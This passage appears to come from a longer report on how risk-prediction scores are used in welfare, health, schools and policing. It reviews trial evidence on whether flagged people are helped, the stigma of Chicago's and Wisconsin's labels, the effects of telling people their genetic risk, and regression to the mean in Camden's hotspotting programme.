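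Staff often have relevant information that the system lacks. A caseworker can see how motivated a jobseeker is, and a GP may know that a patient's daughter has just moved in to help. Behncke and colleagues accept that caseworkers should depart from a recommendation in such cases. But they cite two earlier Swiss studies in which caseworkers, despite what they knew about their clients, did no better at choosing programmes that led to jobs than random assignment would have done.

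This may partly be because caseworkers seldom learn whether their choices worked. They see only their own clients, and often lose track of them once the clients leave the employment office. Some caseworkers also have aims other than getting people into work quickly, so a choice that looks like a mistake in the employment figures may have been deliberate.

The evidence from Dane County is more favourable to human judgement. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's cash bail decisions with and without a risk score's recommendations, and compared both with the decisions the recommendations alone would have produced. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and requiring the judge to follow them would generally have made the decisions less accurate. This does not contradict Kleinberg, Lakkaraju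 and colleagues' finding that an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions, because they studied a machine-learning model in another setting, while the Dane County score is a simple points system.

None of these studies measured how often individual overrides were correct, and the Swiss and Dane County results conflict, so an organisation can't assume that its staff are either right or wrong to ignore a score. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to follow the recommendations during a pilot, so that researchers can at least learn whether the recommendations work. The Welsh scheme shows why the design of such payments matters. It paid GPs to draw up lists and hold meetings, and most stopped using PRISM once they had done so.

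## When the help on offer does not fit the cause of the risk

Staff can act on every flag and still achieve nothing if the help they offer has little to do with why a person is at risk. They can't tell from a risk score whether the help fits, because developers choose variables that predict the outcome, and a programme can't change many of those variables.

### Predictors and levers

A predictor of a bad outcome may be something a programme can't change. A patient who has been in hospital twice this year is more likely than most to be back within a month, but a nurse can't undo the earlier stays. Low family income predicts dropping out of school, but a tutor can't raise a family's income. A lever is a factor that a programme can change to improve the outcome. If a better inhaler would control a patient's asthma and keep her out of hospital, her asthma is a lever.

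A programme can sometimes change a predictor without changing the outcome it predicts. Students who miss a lot of school are less likely to graduate, and a school can often get them to attend more. But if a student stays away because he has already decided to leave, a few more days in class may not alter his chance of graduating, since his absences would be a result of that decision rather than the reason he leaves. The most important variables in a model are therefore not necessarily the ones a programme should try to change.

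A factor that can be changed to reduce risk can also be useless for predicting it. If no student at a school has a counsellor, the lack of one does not help predict which students will drop out, but hiring one might help many of them.

### Two students with the same score

Suppose two first-year college students each have a 40% chance of not returning for a second year. One works nights to pay the rent and has no time to study. The other has time to study but never learned the calculus needed for the courses. A grant might keep the first student enrolled and tutoring might keep the second, but neither form of help would work for the other student. Both have the same risk score, so the college can't use it to decide which help to offer each of them.

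Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) model this problem mathematically in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. Each person has several hidden conditions that together determine the outcome. A planner can measure something about each person and then pay to change one condition. In the simplest version, a student returns only if they meet two conditions, having enough time and knowing calculus.

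Suppose a quarter of 1,600 students lack time and a quarter lack calculus, independently of each other. Then 900 have both and will return, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both. The table shows what the college can do if it knows one fact about each student.

| What the college knows about each student | Help given | Students kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will return (a perfect forecast) | Tutoring for 700 | 300 |
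| Whether the student has enough time | Grants for 400 | 300 |
| Whether calculus is the student's only problem | Tutoring for 300 | 300 |

A perfect forecast identifies all 700 students who will leave, but not what any of them needs. The college can only give them all the same help, which is wasted on 400 of them. Asking students whether they have enough time predicts who will leave less accurately, because it misses the 300 who have time but don't know calculus. But it keeps just as many students with 300 fewer interventions.

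If helping a student costs half of what keeping one is worth, acting on the perfect forecast costs more than it gains, because helping 700 students costs as much as keeping 350 is worth. Acting on the question about time is still clearly worthwhile.

Liu and colleagues call the most useful fact in the table a pivotal measurement, meaning one that shows a particular action will be enough. Their medical example is loss of taste and smell, which points to COVID more clearly than a cough does. They prove that when every condition and the outcome can only be good or bad, a perfect forecast is the best single thing to know only if one action would work for everyone. They also show that when the planner can measure several things, the forecast is usually still not among the best choices.

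The model assumes that the planner already knows how the conditions produce the outcome and that every measurement takes equal effort. But a college can easily produce a forecast from its records, while interviewing 1,600 students about their jobs and their maths takes a lot of work. It could use the forecast to find the 700 and then ask only them whether they have enough time. Grants for the 400 who do not, and tutoring for the 300 who do, would keep 600 students. A risk score is a good start if somebody then finds the reason for the risk before choosing the help.

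### Online help for patients with suicidal thoughts

Four American health systems routinely give outpatients a nine-item depression questionnaire. One item asks how often they have had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. In the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues randomised 18,882 patients who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" (*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, 2022).

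One group continued with usual care and never heard from the researchers. The second group was offered care management on top of usual care. For up to a year, a care manager would message them regularly through their online health record, assess their suicide risk, recommend follow-up care and encourage them to get it.

The third group was offered online training in four skills: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, opposite action and paced breathing. A coach would send messages encouraging them to practise. The skills come from dialectical behaviour therapy, an intensive treatment that combines individual and group sessions.

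*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, explains that the researchers assigned patients to groups before asking whether they wanted help. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering each programme to everyone identified, and a health system has to choose whether to make that offer.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
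|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond 3 months | – | 26% | 12% |
| Took part beyond 9 months | – | 17% | 2% |
| Harmed themselves within 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) | – | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

In all, 540 patients harmed themselves, 45 of them fatally. Compared with usual care, offering care management made no significant difference to self-harm. Offering skills training significantly increased self-harm, by about one extra patient for every 120 offered it.

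The low take-up limits what the care management result shows about the programme itself. If care management had halved self-harm among the 31% who took part, and their risk was otherwise average, the risk for the whole group would have fallen by about 15%. That is just within the confidence interval, so the trial can't exclude such a benefit, though nothing in the results suggests it.

The increase in self-harm with skills training might be partly an artefact, because patients in touch with a coach may have been more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. When the researchers counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91), which suggests that patients did not merely report more. When they added injuries and poisonings that doctors had not originally recorded as self-harm, the ratio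 was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41), which leaves some room for that explanation. Neither result is statistically significant alone, so the evidence of harm is worrying but not conclusive.

Simon and colleagues suspect that some patients found the help too limited and became more discouraged, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that in both programmes, self-harm was most common among patients who started and then stopped within three months, and least common among those who declined the offer. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because patients chose whether to start and stop, and those who stopped early may already have been worse off. Simon also points out that staff could not immediately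 tell how patients were reacting to their messages.

A more selective risk score might not have made either programme work. In their talk on the trial, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, Simon and Shortreed (2021) reported no clear difference in the effect of either offer between patients with different predicted risks of suicide. But there were so few events that they could have missed a moderate difference.

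The trial provides little evidence about more intensive treatment. *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality* lists one British trial in which the full therapy took 48 hours of individual sessions and 120 hours of group sessions. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* describes a trial with 173 adolescents in which 49.3% of those who had the full therapy had stopped harming themselves at follow-up, compared with 29.7% of those who had a different therapy.

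The people in the two kinds of trial also differed. Earlier trials of intensive therapy enrolled a few hundred people who wanted treatment, while 44% of the patients Simon and colleagues planned to offer help never replied to three rounds of invitations. Simon and Shortreed ask whether they skipped a step by changing the treatment and the patients at the same time. An editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) similarly suggests that the delivery may have failed rather than the therapies behind it. Brief help can work, since the World Health Organization's short education session with follow-up contact reduced deaths.

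### Early warnings in schools

Wisconsin did not tell schools what to do about a red label. Other early-warning systems include a procedure for choosing and delivering help, and researchers have tested two of these systems in randomised trials.

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to adopt the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System immediately or a year later. Schools using the system follow seven steps to review data, match students with help and check their progress. The study covered 37,671 students in their first or second year.

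| After one year | Schools with the system | Control schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had low average grades | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. Both are large for a first year, especially since nearly all the schools followed the seven steps poorly. Schools with the system were more likely to have a team responsible for students at risk, but they did not review data more often or offer more or different interventions. Faria and colleagues do not know how the system reduced absence and course failure. They also caution that these measures predict whether students graduate but may not affect it, so the schools may have improved both without raising graduation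 rates.

The second trial, reported in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019), covered 41 high schools in one state. Schools in the programme got an extra half-time facilitator, who brought teachers and counsellors together to discuss students with warning signs and plan help for them. The facilitator and outside support cost about $44,000 per school a year, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education.

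The programme had no significant effect on either outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, the attendance rate and the share of course credits earned. Fewer students were chronically absent, but course failure did not fall significantly. The attendance results may be mixed because chronic absence has a cut-off, usually 10% of school days. In a 180-day year, a student who misses 18 days is chronically absent and one who misses 17 is not, so small improvements in attendance among students near the cut-off can reduce chronic absence while barely changing average attendance.

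Mac Iver and colleagues think the programme made little difference because ideas about early warnings had spread so widely that the control schools were already doing much the same. The result is therefore weak evidence against early-warning systems in general, but it suggests that a school already using these methods is unlikely to gain much from a half-time facilitator.

Yusuf Canbolat, a researcher at the Center for Education Policy Research, studied attendance alerts in Pasco County, Florida. The district's system alerted teachers and social workers when a student had missed seven days of school, and again at 18. The alerts prompted staff to contact the family and stress the importance of coming to school, according to the center's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*. Canbolat compared students just above and below each threshold. Education Week (2024) reports that the alerts improved attendance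 only at the 18-day threshold, and only for students from better-off families.

Canbolat points out that low-income students are more likely to have jobs, look after siblings, lack healthcare or have unreliable transport. Reminding parents that school matters does not fix a transport problem. The study did not test this explanation. According to KQED's *Early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school*, schools also had so many flagged students that they concentrated on the worst cases. That could explain why the first alert had no effect, but not why results differed between richer and poorer students at the second, unless staff also put more effort into the richer ones.

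### Case management in Michigan

People visit emergency departments repeatedly for many reasons, including addiction, diabetes and homelessness. In Livingston and Washtenaw counties, Michigan, 11 agencies worked together to address these problems. A model used a year of hospital records to predict how often each resident would visit an emergency department in the next six months. *Predictive Model-Driven Hotspotting to Decrease Emergency Department Visits* (Post, Lapedis and colleagues, 2021) randomised patients from the top of the model's ranking to an offer of case management either immediately or after six months.

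The model identified the right people, since the 905 patients in the trial had averaged about four emergency visits in the previous six months. But of the 486 who were due an immediate offer, only 131 (27%) agreed to take part. Another 175 refused, case workers could not reach 96, and 48 had died. Over the next six months, the patients due an immediate offer averaged 0.14 more emergency visits than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 fewer to 0.55 more).

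The trial had too few participants to show that case management itself is useless. If it had prevented one visit for each patient who took part, the average for the group would have fallen by 0.27, right at the edge of the interval. Participants had averaged 5.2 visits in the previous six months, so preventing one each would have been a worthwhile benefit.

Post and colleagues suggest that six months of follow-up may have been too short, that the agencies needed more time to learn to work together, and that some patients in both groups already had a case manager. A typical patient also took 27 days to accept or decline, about a sixth of the follow-up period. The similar programme in Camden, New Jersey, did not reduce hospital readmissions either.

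The way patients reached the agencies may also have mattered. About 60% went to an agency that already knew them, and the rest went to whichever had room. A case worker listed a patient's needs and looked for suitable services only after the patient agreed to take part. This made practical sense, but it meant the first offer did not depend on why the patient kept coming to hospital. Someone who needs housing, for example, has little reason to agree to take part after an unexplained phone call about coordinating care.

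### Too weak, aimed at the wrong cause, or too late

A programme may have no effect because it offers too little of the right help, addresses a problem the person does not have, or comes too late. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and a trial that compares one programme with usual care can't show which one occurred.

If help is too weak, more of it should work better. The *ACCESS study* (2015) tested a package of care for people who came to hospital after harming themselves and found little effect on how many came back. Its researchers thought the dose of problem-solving therapy may have been too small, and about half the people offered the therapy never received it.

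The best way to check such a suspicion is to randomly assign patients to different doses. Researchers did this with dialectical behaviour therapy, giving 240 adults with borderline personality disorder either six or 12 months of it. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* reports that the shorter course was no worse at reducing self-harm. Comparing patients who chose to stay with those who quit can't replace this kind of trial. Weakness alone also doesn't explain the skills training result well, because help that is too weak should leave self-harm unchanged, not increase it.

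More help won't work if it addresses the wrong problem. Researchers can check whether the help fits by recording the likely causes of each person's risk before randomising anyone. In Pasco County, they could ask families why a student was missing school. If phone calls worked when parents had not realised how many days their child had missed, but failed when the family had no car, the district would know that it needed to arrange transport as well as make calls. A more direct test would randomise flagged students to either the usual call or help chosen for their problem. Researchers should also measure whether the help changes what it is meant to change. If calls convince parents that attendance matters and the students still don't come, something else is keeping them away.

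When a programme does not improve results, it can be hard to tell whether its help came too late or was too weak. One example is Diplomas Now, which combines early-warning data with extra support. After a year, it had not improved results for the two-thirds of new high-school students who already had poor grades or other warning signs in eighth grade, according to Education Week (2016). William Corrin, who worked on the evaluation, wondered whether these students needed more time, or whether even this much support did not match their needs.

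Researchers can test whether help comes too late by randomising when it starts and following both groups to the same age. Schools could start earlier. In *Preventing Student Disengagement*, Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver followed almost 13,000 students from 1996 to 2004 and found that four warning signs in sixth grade, three years before high school, could identify 60% of those who would not graduate. But the signs did not identify the other 40%. A school that offered help only in sixth grade would miss these students, so it would still need something that works for older students.

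## Stigma and other effects of being labelled high-risk

Help that does not fit the cause of a person's risk may achieve nothing, but the high-risk label that prompted it can still affect that person. Officials may treat people with the label more harshly, and those people may lose confidence. Others may hide their problems or stay away from a service to avoid the label.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

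In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The list was based on an Illinois Institute of Technology model that estimated the chance that someone with an arrest record would become a homicide victim. The model used only two facts about each person: how many of the people they had been arrested with later became homicide victims, and how many such victims were one step further away in the network of joint arrests. Headquarters staff then combined the scores with police intelligence to decide who went on the list.

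The department called these people "persons of interest" but gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do about them. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found that most districts simply told officers to visit the people on the list, or to make contact if they noticed them. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at police performance meetings. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal programme, in which the commander or a deputy visited people with someone from a non-profit that coordinated services for former offenders.

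The department would not randomise who went on the list, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim. They could do this because some people with high scores had been left off. Some districts had more high scorers than places on the list, while others had so few that they listed people with lower scores. The researchers used each person's score, age, arrests and other characteristics to estimate their probability p of being listed, then weighted each unlisted person by p/(1 − p). An unlisted person with a 50% chance of being listed therefore counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.

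The weighted group was similar to the listed group in most respects, averaging 18 previous arrests compared with 19. Its average risk score was still lower (209 compared with 269), so the researchers also adjusted for that. They then compared the two groups' outcomes over the following year. The approximate confidence intervals in the table come from their standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
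|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |

The list did not measurably protect anyone, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. But the researchers found similar falls when they tested earlier, hypothetical release dates, going back to October 2012, so the decline had probably begun before the list came out.

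The list was too inaccurate to have made much difference to Chicago's homicides anyway. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were on it, so even if the police had saved all three, homicides would have fallen by less than 1%. The list did identify people in unusual danger, since about 0.7% of them became homicide victims, compared with 0.4% of the other people with a link to a victim and 0.003% of residents with no criminal record. Saunders and colleagues report that a later version was much better at predicting a broader outcome: according to its developers, 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

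### Why police arrested more people on the list

The groups differed significantly only in arrests for shootings, and the numbers were very small, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched comparison group. The researchers tested five outcomes (the four in the table and a combined measure). If the five tests were independent, at least one would produce a result this strong by chance about 7% of the time.

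If the difference is real, one possible reason is that officers were watching people on the list more closely. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a contact card, which officers fill in after stopping or speaking to someone. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of listing on arrests came through this contact. On the logarithmic scale of their model, the effect through contact was only about 0.01 (0.41 for the effect of listing on contact, multiplied by 0.024 for the effect of contact on arrests), compared with a direct effect of 1.06. Extra contact therefore explained almost none of the difference, although nine arrests are not much evidence for such an analysis.

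The police department gave the researchers another explanation: officers investigating a shooting looked through the list for suspects. This would produce arrests without any extra contact on the street. It would also mean that the police used a prediction of who might be shot to look for people who had shot someone else, even though the model did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders.

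A more worrying possibility is that being listed led some people to commit shootings. Saunders and colleagues think this is unlikely, because nothing in the interviews or meetings suggested a surge in violence, and no other outcome clearly worsened. They tried to check whether the shootings had happened before the list existed, but the police records had dates for only five of the nine. Four of those five came after the list, a similar proportion to the comparison group's, so the dates do not show whether being listed contributed to the shootings.

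Alternatively, the list may have had no effect on arrests. Headquarters staff used police intelligence to choose some people over others with similar scores, and may have picked those whom officers already suspected of violence. The weighting could not correct for suspicions that were not in the data.

Officers may have used the list to find suspects, which would fit the mediation result and the department's own account. But police may already have suspected the people on it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. It is also unclear whether the extra arrests were harmful. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have improved justice by identifying more of the people responsible for shootings, but they counted arrests rather than convictions, so their data cannot show how many of those arrested were guilty.

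### What happened to the scores afterwards

The police later scored far more people, reaching 399,412 by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they were convicted. It could therefore score someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour, but it did not score shooting victims who had never been arrested.

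All sworn officers could see the scores, and from March 2015 the department mentioned them in arrest reports, which some outside agencies could read. It also shared scores with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. Some officers misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

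The police department used the scores to help decide who received a "custom notification", a visit meant to connect people at risk with social services. But under the department's rules, someone who had received a visit could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the department also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts. The inspector general does not say how often a score led to a harsher charge, so the size of this harm is unknown.

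The label was also hard to lose. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores. Because the model counted arrests, an arrest made partly because of someone's score could raise their next one. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

### Dropout labels in Wisconsin

Wisconsin gave schools its dropout labels with little explanation. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* quotes one superintendent: "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The state's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch were among the main variables. Middle schools in Racine once used the labels to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive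 students to a separate classroom. As in Chicago, officials used a prediction of who might need help to identify people who might cause trouble.

Students told The Markup that the labels were stigmatising and discouraging. Mia Townsend, a Black student at a high school near Milwaukee, worried that the state was using the algorithm to make people feel inferior when it could have been improving their schools. Her schoolmate Maurice Newton said that a high-risk label does not motivate struggling students to graduate. But both learned of the system only when a reporter contacted them, and other students The Markup interviewed were also surprised to hear of it. Their reactions show how such a label can feel, but it can't directly discourage students who don't know about it. It could still harm them by lowering their teachers' expectations.

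The Markup warns that the labels may have affected how teachers saw students of colour, but it did not measure this. In its informal survey, 80 of more than 400 districts replied, and 38% of those said they used the predictions. The threshold comparison by Perdomo and colleagues, the best available check, suggests that a red label probably did no great harm on average compared with a yellow one, at least for students near the threshold.

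### Telling people about their risk

Researchers have mainly used genetic tests to study the effect of telling people their own risk. Before the trials, there was reason to think that people told they had a high genetic risk of diabetes might exercise more, but also that they might decide the disease was inevitable and give up.

On average, they seem to do neither. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 studies that compared people given an estimate of their genetic risk with people given a different kind of estimate or none.

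| Behaviour | Studies | Participants | Effect of genetic risk information (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.24) |
| More physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations (−0.13 to 0.08) |

None of these effects was statistically significant, although the one on diet came close. Hollands and colleagues also found no increase in depression or anxiety, and no clear evidence that bad news affected behaviour more than good news. Most of the studies had weaknesses that could have biased their results, and the confidence interval for smoking is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and a serious harm.

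One of the stronger trials in the review randomised 569 adults in England to lifestyle advice alone, or to the same advice with either a genetic or a conventional estimate of their diabetes risk. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* reports that 98% completed the trial. The researchers measured physical activity objectively instead of relying on self-reports, and found that neither estimate had a significant effect after eight weeks.

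Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, randomised 3,177 Finnish adults to receive estimates of their diabetes and heart disease risk with or without genetic information. About 80 days later, the two groups reported similar levels of exercise, drinking, and fruit and vegetable consumption. They were about equally likely to have sought medical care because of their results (9.0% with genetic information and 8.5% without). However, 62% of participants did not return the survey about their habits, and 87% did not return the one about medical care. Because both groups received a risk estimate, the trial measured only the effect of adding genetic information.

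A label can have a larger effect on what people feel and do in the next hour. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested people's genes, then told them at random that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene. The gene was linked to exercise capacity in one experiment, with 116 people, and to obesity in another, with 107. Participants ran on a treadmill in the first experiment and ate a meal in the second. A week later, they returned, received their assigned result and repeated the task.

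People told they had the high-risk exercise gene stopped sooner on the second run, and their lungs took in less air and removed carbon dioxide less efficiently. People told they had the protective version did about as well as before. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people told they were protected from obesity produced two and a half times as much of a hormone that signals fullness, while the level changed little in those told they were at high risk. Some of these effects were larger than those of the genes themselves.

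The experiments show that even a false label can change the body's responses, but the high-risk label made people worse in only one of the two experiments. Participants had also just read how the gene was supposed to affect them. They learned the truth within about an hour, so the experiments can't show whether such effects last or lead to illness. In Stanford University's *Stanford researchers found that receiving genetic information can alter a person's risk* (2018), the researchers say that people who deliver genetic test results should know that the news may have effects of its own, but that their findings do not show genetic testing to be good or bad.

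In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) gave 76 healthy volunteers made-up genetic results. They told 26 that their genes made them highly sensitive to stress. The rest heard that they had low sensitivity, and half of these also heard that they had a high risk of diabetes. All the volunteers then did a mock job interview and a difficult arithmetic test. Those told that they were sensitive to stress were more worried by their result and felt more restless at some points, but their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormone levels did not respond differently. The experiment was small, so it could have missed modest physical effects.

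Vogel and colleagues also describe a study of people who carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Carriers whom researchers had told about the variant eight months earlier did worse on memory tests than carriers who did not know they had it. This suggests that some effects may last, especially when a later test reminds people of the label. But these experiments do not show how people respond to a label from a school or the police, which carries a different kind of judgement from a laboratory result about disease.

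### Staying away and hiding problems

Risk scoring can also do harm before anyone is labelled high-risk, if people avoid a service because they fear what a high score will lead to. Suppose 1,000 people use a counselling service that lowers each person's chance of a crisis by 4 percentage points, averting 40 crises. The service then starts scoring its clients and gives extra help to the 100 at highest risk, which lowers their chance of a crisis by another 10 points and averts 10 more crises.

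Now suppose that some clients leave because they fear the service will report high scores to their employer or the police. Let B be the number of crises averted by ordinary counselling, S the additional number averted by scoring if everyone stays, and d the share of clients who leave. If people at every level of risk are equally likely to leave, the net number of crises averted by scoring is

(1 − d)(B + S) − B

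This is zero when d = S/(B + S), which is 20% here. If more than 20% of clients leave, scoring does more harm than good.

But the people at highest risk may have the most reason to leave. If 50 of the 100 highest-risk clients leave and everyone else stays, the extra help averts only 5 crises, and losing ordinary counselling causes 2 others. The net number of crises averted falls from 10 to 3, although the service has lost only 5% of its clients. The same calculation applies to a clinic, or to a chatbot whose users fear being reported.

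There is little direct evidence on how many people leave when an organisation introduces a risk score. Researchers have more often measured what people conceal when an organisation can identify them. American soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan had to complete a non-anonymous health assessment that asked about their mental health. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* reports a study in which returning soldiers were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems when they answered similar questions anonymously. One of the researchers said soldiers worried about their careers and what others would think of them.

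In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) tested this more directly with British troops in Iraq. They alternated two versions of a questionnaire, so that 315 people answered anonymously and 296 gave their contact details. The anonymous group reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but not significantly more symptoms of common mental disorders. Being identifiable therefore seems to make people hide some problems more than others.

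Concealment can also make a screening programme miss people with known conditions. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* compared the answers that American service members gave before deploying to Afghanistan in 2007 with their medical records. About 4.2% had a recent mental health diagnosis, but only 48.2% of those said yes when asked whether they had sought mental health care in the past year. Anyone relying on that answer would have missed more than half of them. Some may have forgotten or misunderstood the question, so the study does not prove that they deliberately hid their diagnoses.

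Airline pilots have a stronger reason to hide symptoms, because they can lose the medical certificate they need to fly. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 French pilots, in which 28.3% said they did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they could lose their certificate. The survey measured what pilots said they would do, and those who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

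Hiding an illness can be dangerous. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that pilots' unreported health problems, including but not limited to mental illness, were related to at least 5% of fatal accidents in 2015 in American general aviation, which excludes scheduled airlines. Many countries have responded by requiring doctors to report pilots who are unfit to fly. This can catch pilots who see a doctor but don't tell the authorities, but it also gives pilots a reason not to see a doctor. The accident study did not measure how many pilots stay away.

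None of this research tested whether people change their behaviour to lower a score calculated by a statistical model. Lowering a score is easy when it depends on a questionnaire and much harder when it depends on age or past arrests. A patient can still keep a diagnosis out of the records by never asking for help, but this would make the score less accurate and leave the illness untreated.

### When a label helps

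A high-risk label can also get people help they want. A British study, BARCODE1, invited men with a high genetic risk of prostate cancer to screening. *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score* describes interviews with 18 participants, who reported little short-term distress and said the study benefited both themselves and others. However, 18 interviews with people who volunteered for a study are weak evidence of how most people would react. Some people may also be relieved to learn why they are struggling or that someone has noticed.

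A randomised trial with 948 people provides better evidence of a benefit. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* reports that giving people a personal estimate of their genetic risk of melanoma, a skin cancer, reduced sunburn by 28% (95% confidence interval 4% to 46%) and led women to have better skin examinations. The estimates did not reduce exposure to ultraviolet light. They may have helped where other risk estimates did not because wearing a hat or checking a mole is easier than giving up smoking, but the trial did not test that explanation.

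A label is also more useful if help follows immediately. *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, describes an earlier study in which more soldiers took up care when they saw a mental health professional right after screening than when they were referred to a later appointment elsewhere.

People also need to trust that asking for help will not lead to punishment. In the French survey, 54% of pilots said they would report their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that this would not affect their careers. A regulator can't promise that to a pilot who is too ill to fly, but it can offer treatment and a clear way back to work. In Chicago, the police could have kept the scores out of arrest reports and charging decisions. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommends that any future programme limit access to the scores to people who need them, monitor how they use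 them, and treat arrests that led to a conviction differently from those that did not.

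## How a failing programme can look successful

Researchers detected most of the failures described so far only because they had a comparison group. An organisation without one can see only whether flagged people do better after the programme starts. They often do, even if the programme is useless, because it selected them when they were doing unusually badly.

### Regression to the mean

Cases picked at an extreme moment tend to become less extreme without any intervention, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients. In any six months, each of its 100 chronically ill patients has a 60% chance of going into hospital, and each of the other 900 has a 10% chance. The clinic enrols everyone who went into hospital in the past six months, which is about 60 of the chronically ill and 90 of the others. Over the next six months, about 36 of the 60 and 9 of the 90 go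 into hospital. The share admitted falls from 100% to 30%, although nobody's risk has changed and nobody has had any help.

Something similar happened in Camden, a poor city in New Jersey. Jeffrey Brenner, a family doctor there, founded the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers. The Coalition used daily hospital data to find patients with unusually many admissions, a practice called hotspotting, and chose them by simple rules instead of a statistical model. After the patients left hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home, went with them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

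A 2011 article in The New Yorker made the programme famous, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews evaluations of social programmes. The first 36 patients had gone from 62 hospital and emergency visits a month to 37, and their monthly hospital bills had fallen by 56%. The article acknowledged that some patients might have improved on their own, but still called the savings "almost certainly, revolutionary". Federal money helped other cities copy the programme.

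Brenner still wanted a randomised trial. Between 2014 and 2017, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020). All had at least two chronic conditions and had been in hospital in the six months before the stay in which they enrolled.

| Within 180 days of leaving hospital | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
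| Back in hospital at least once | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Average number of readmissions | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| Average days in hospital | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Average payments to hospitals | $18,130 | $17,650 |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the programme (95% confidence interval 6.0 lower to 7.6 higher).

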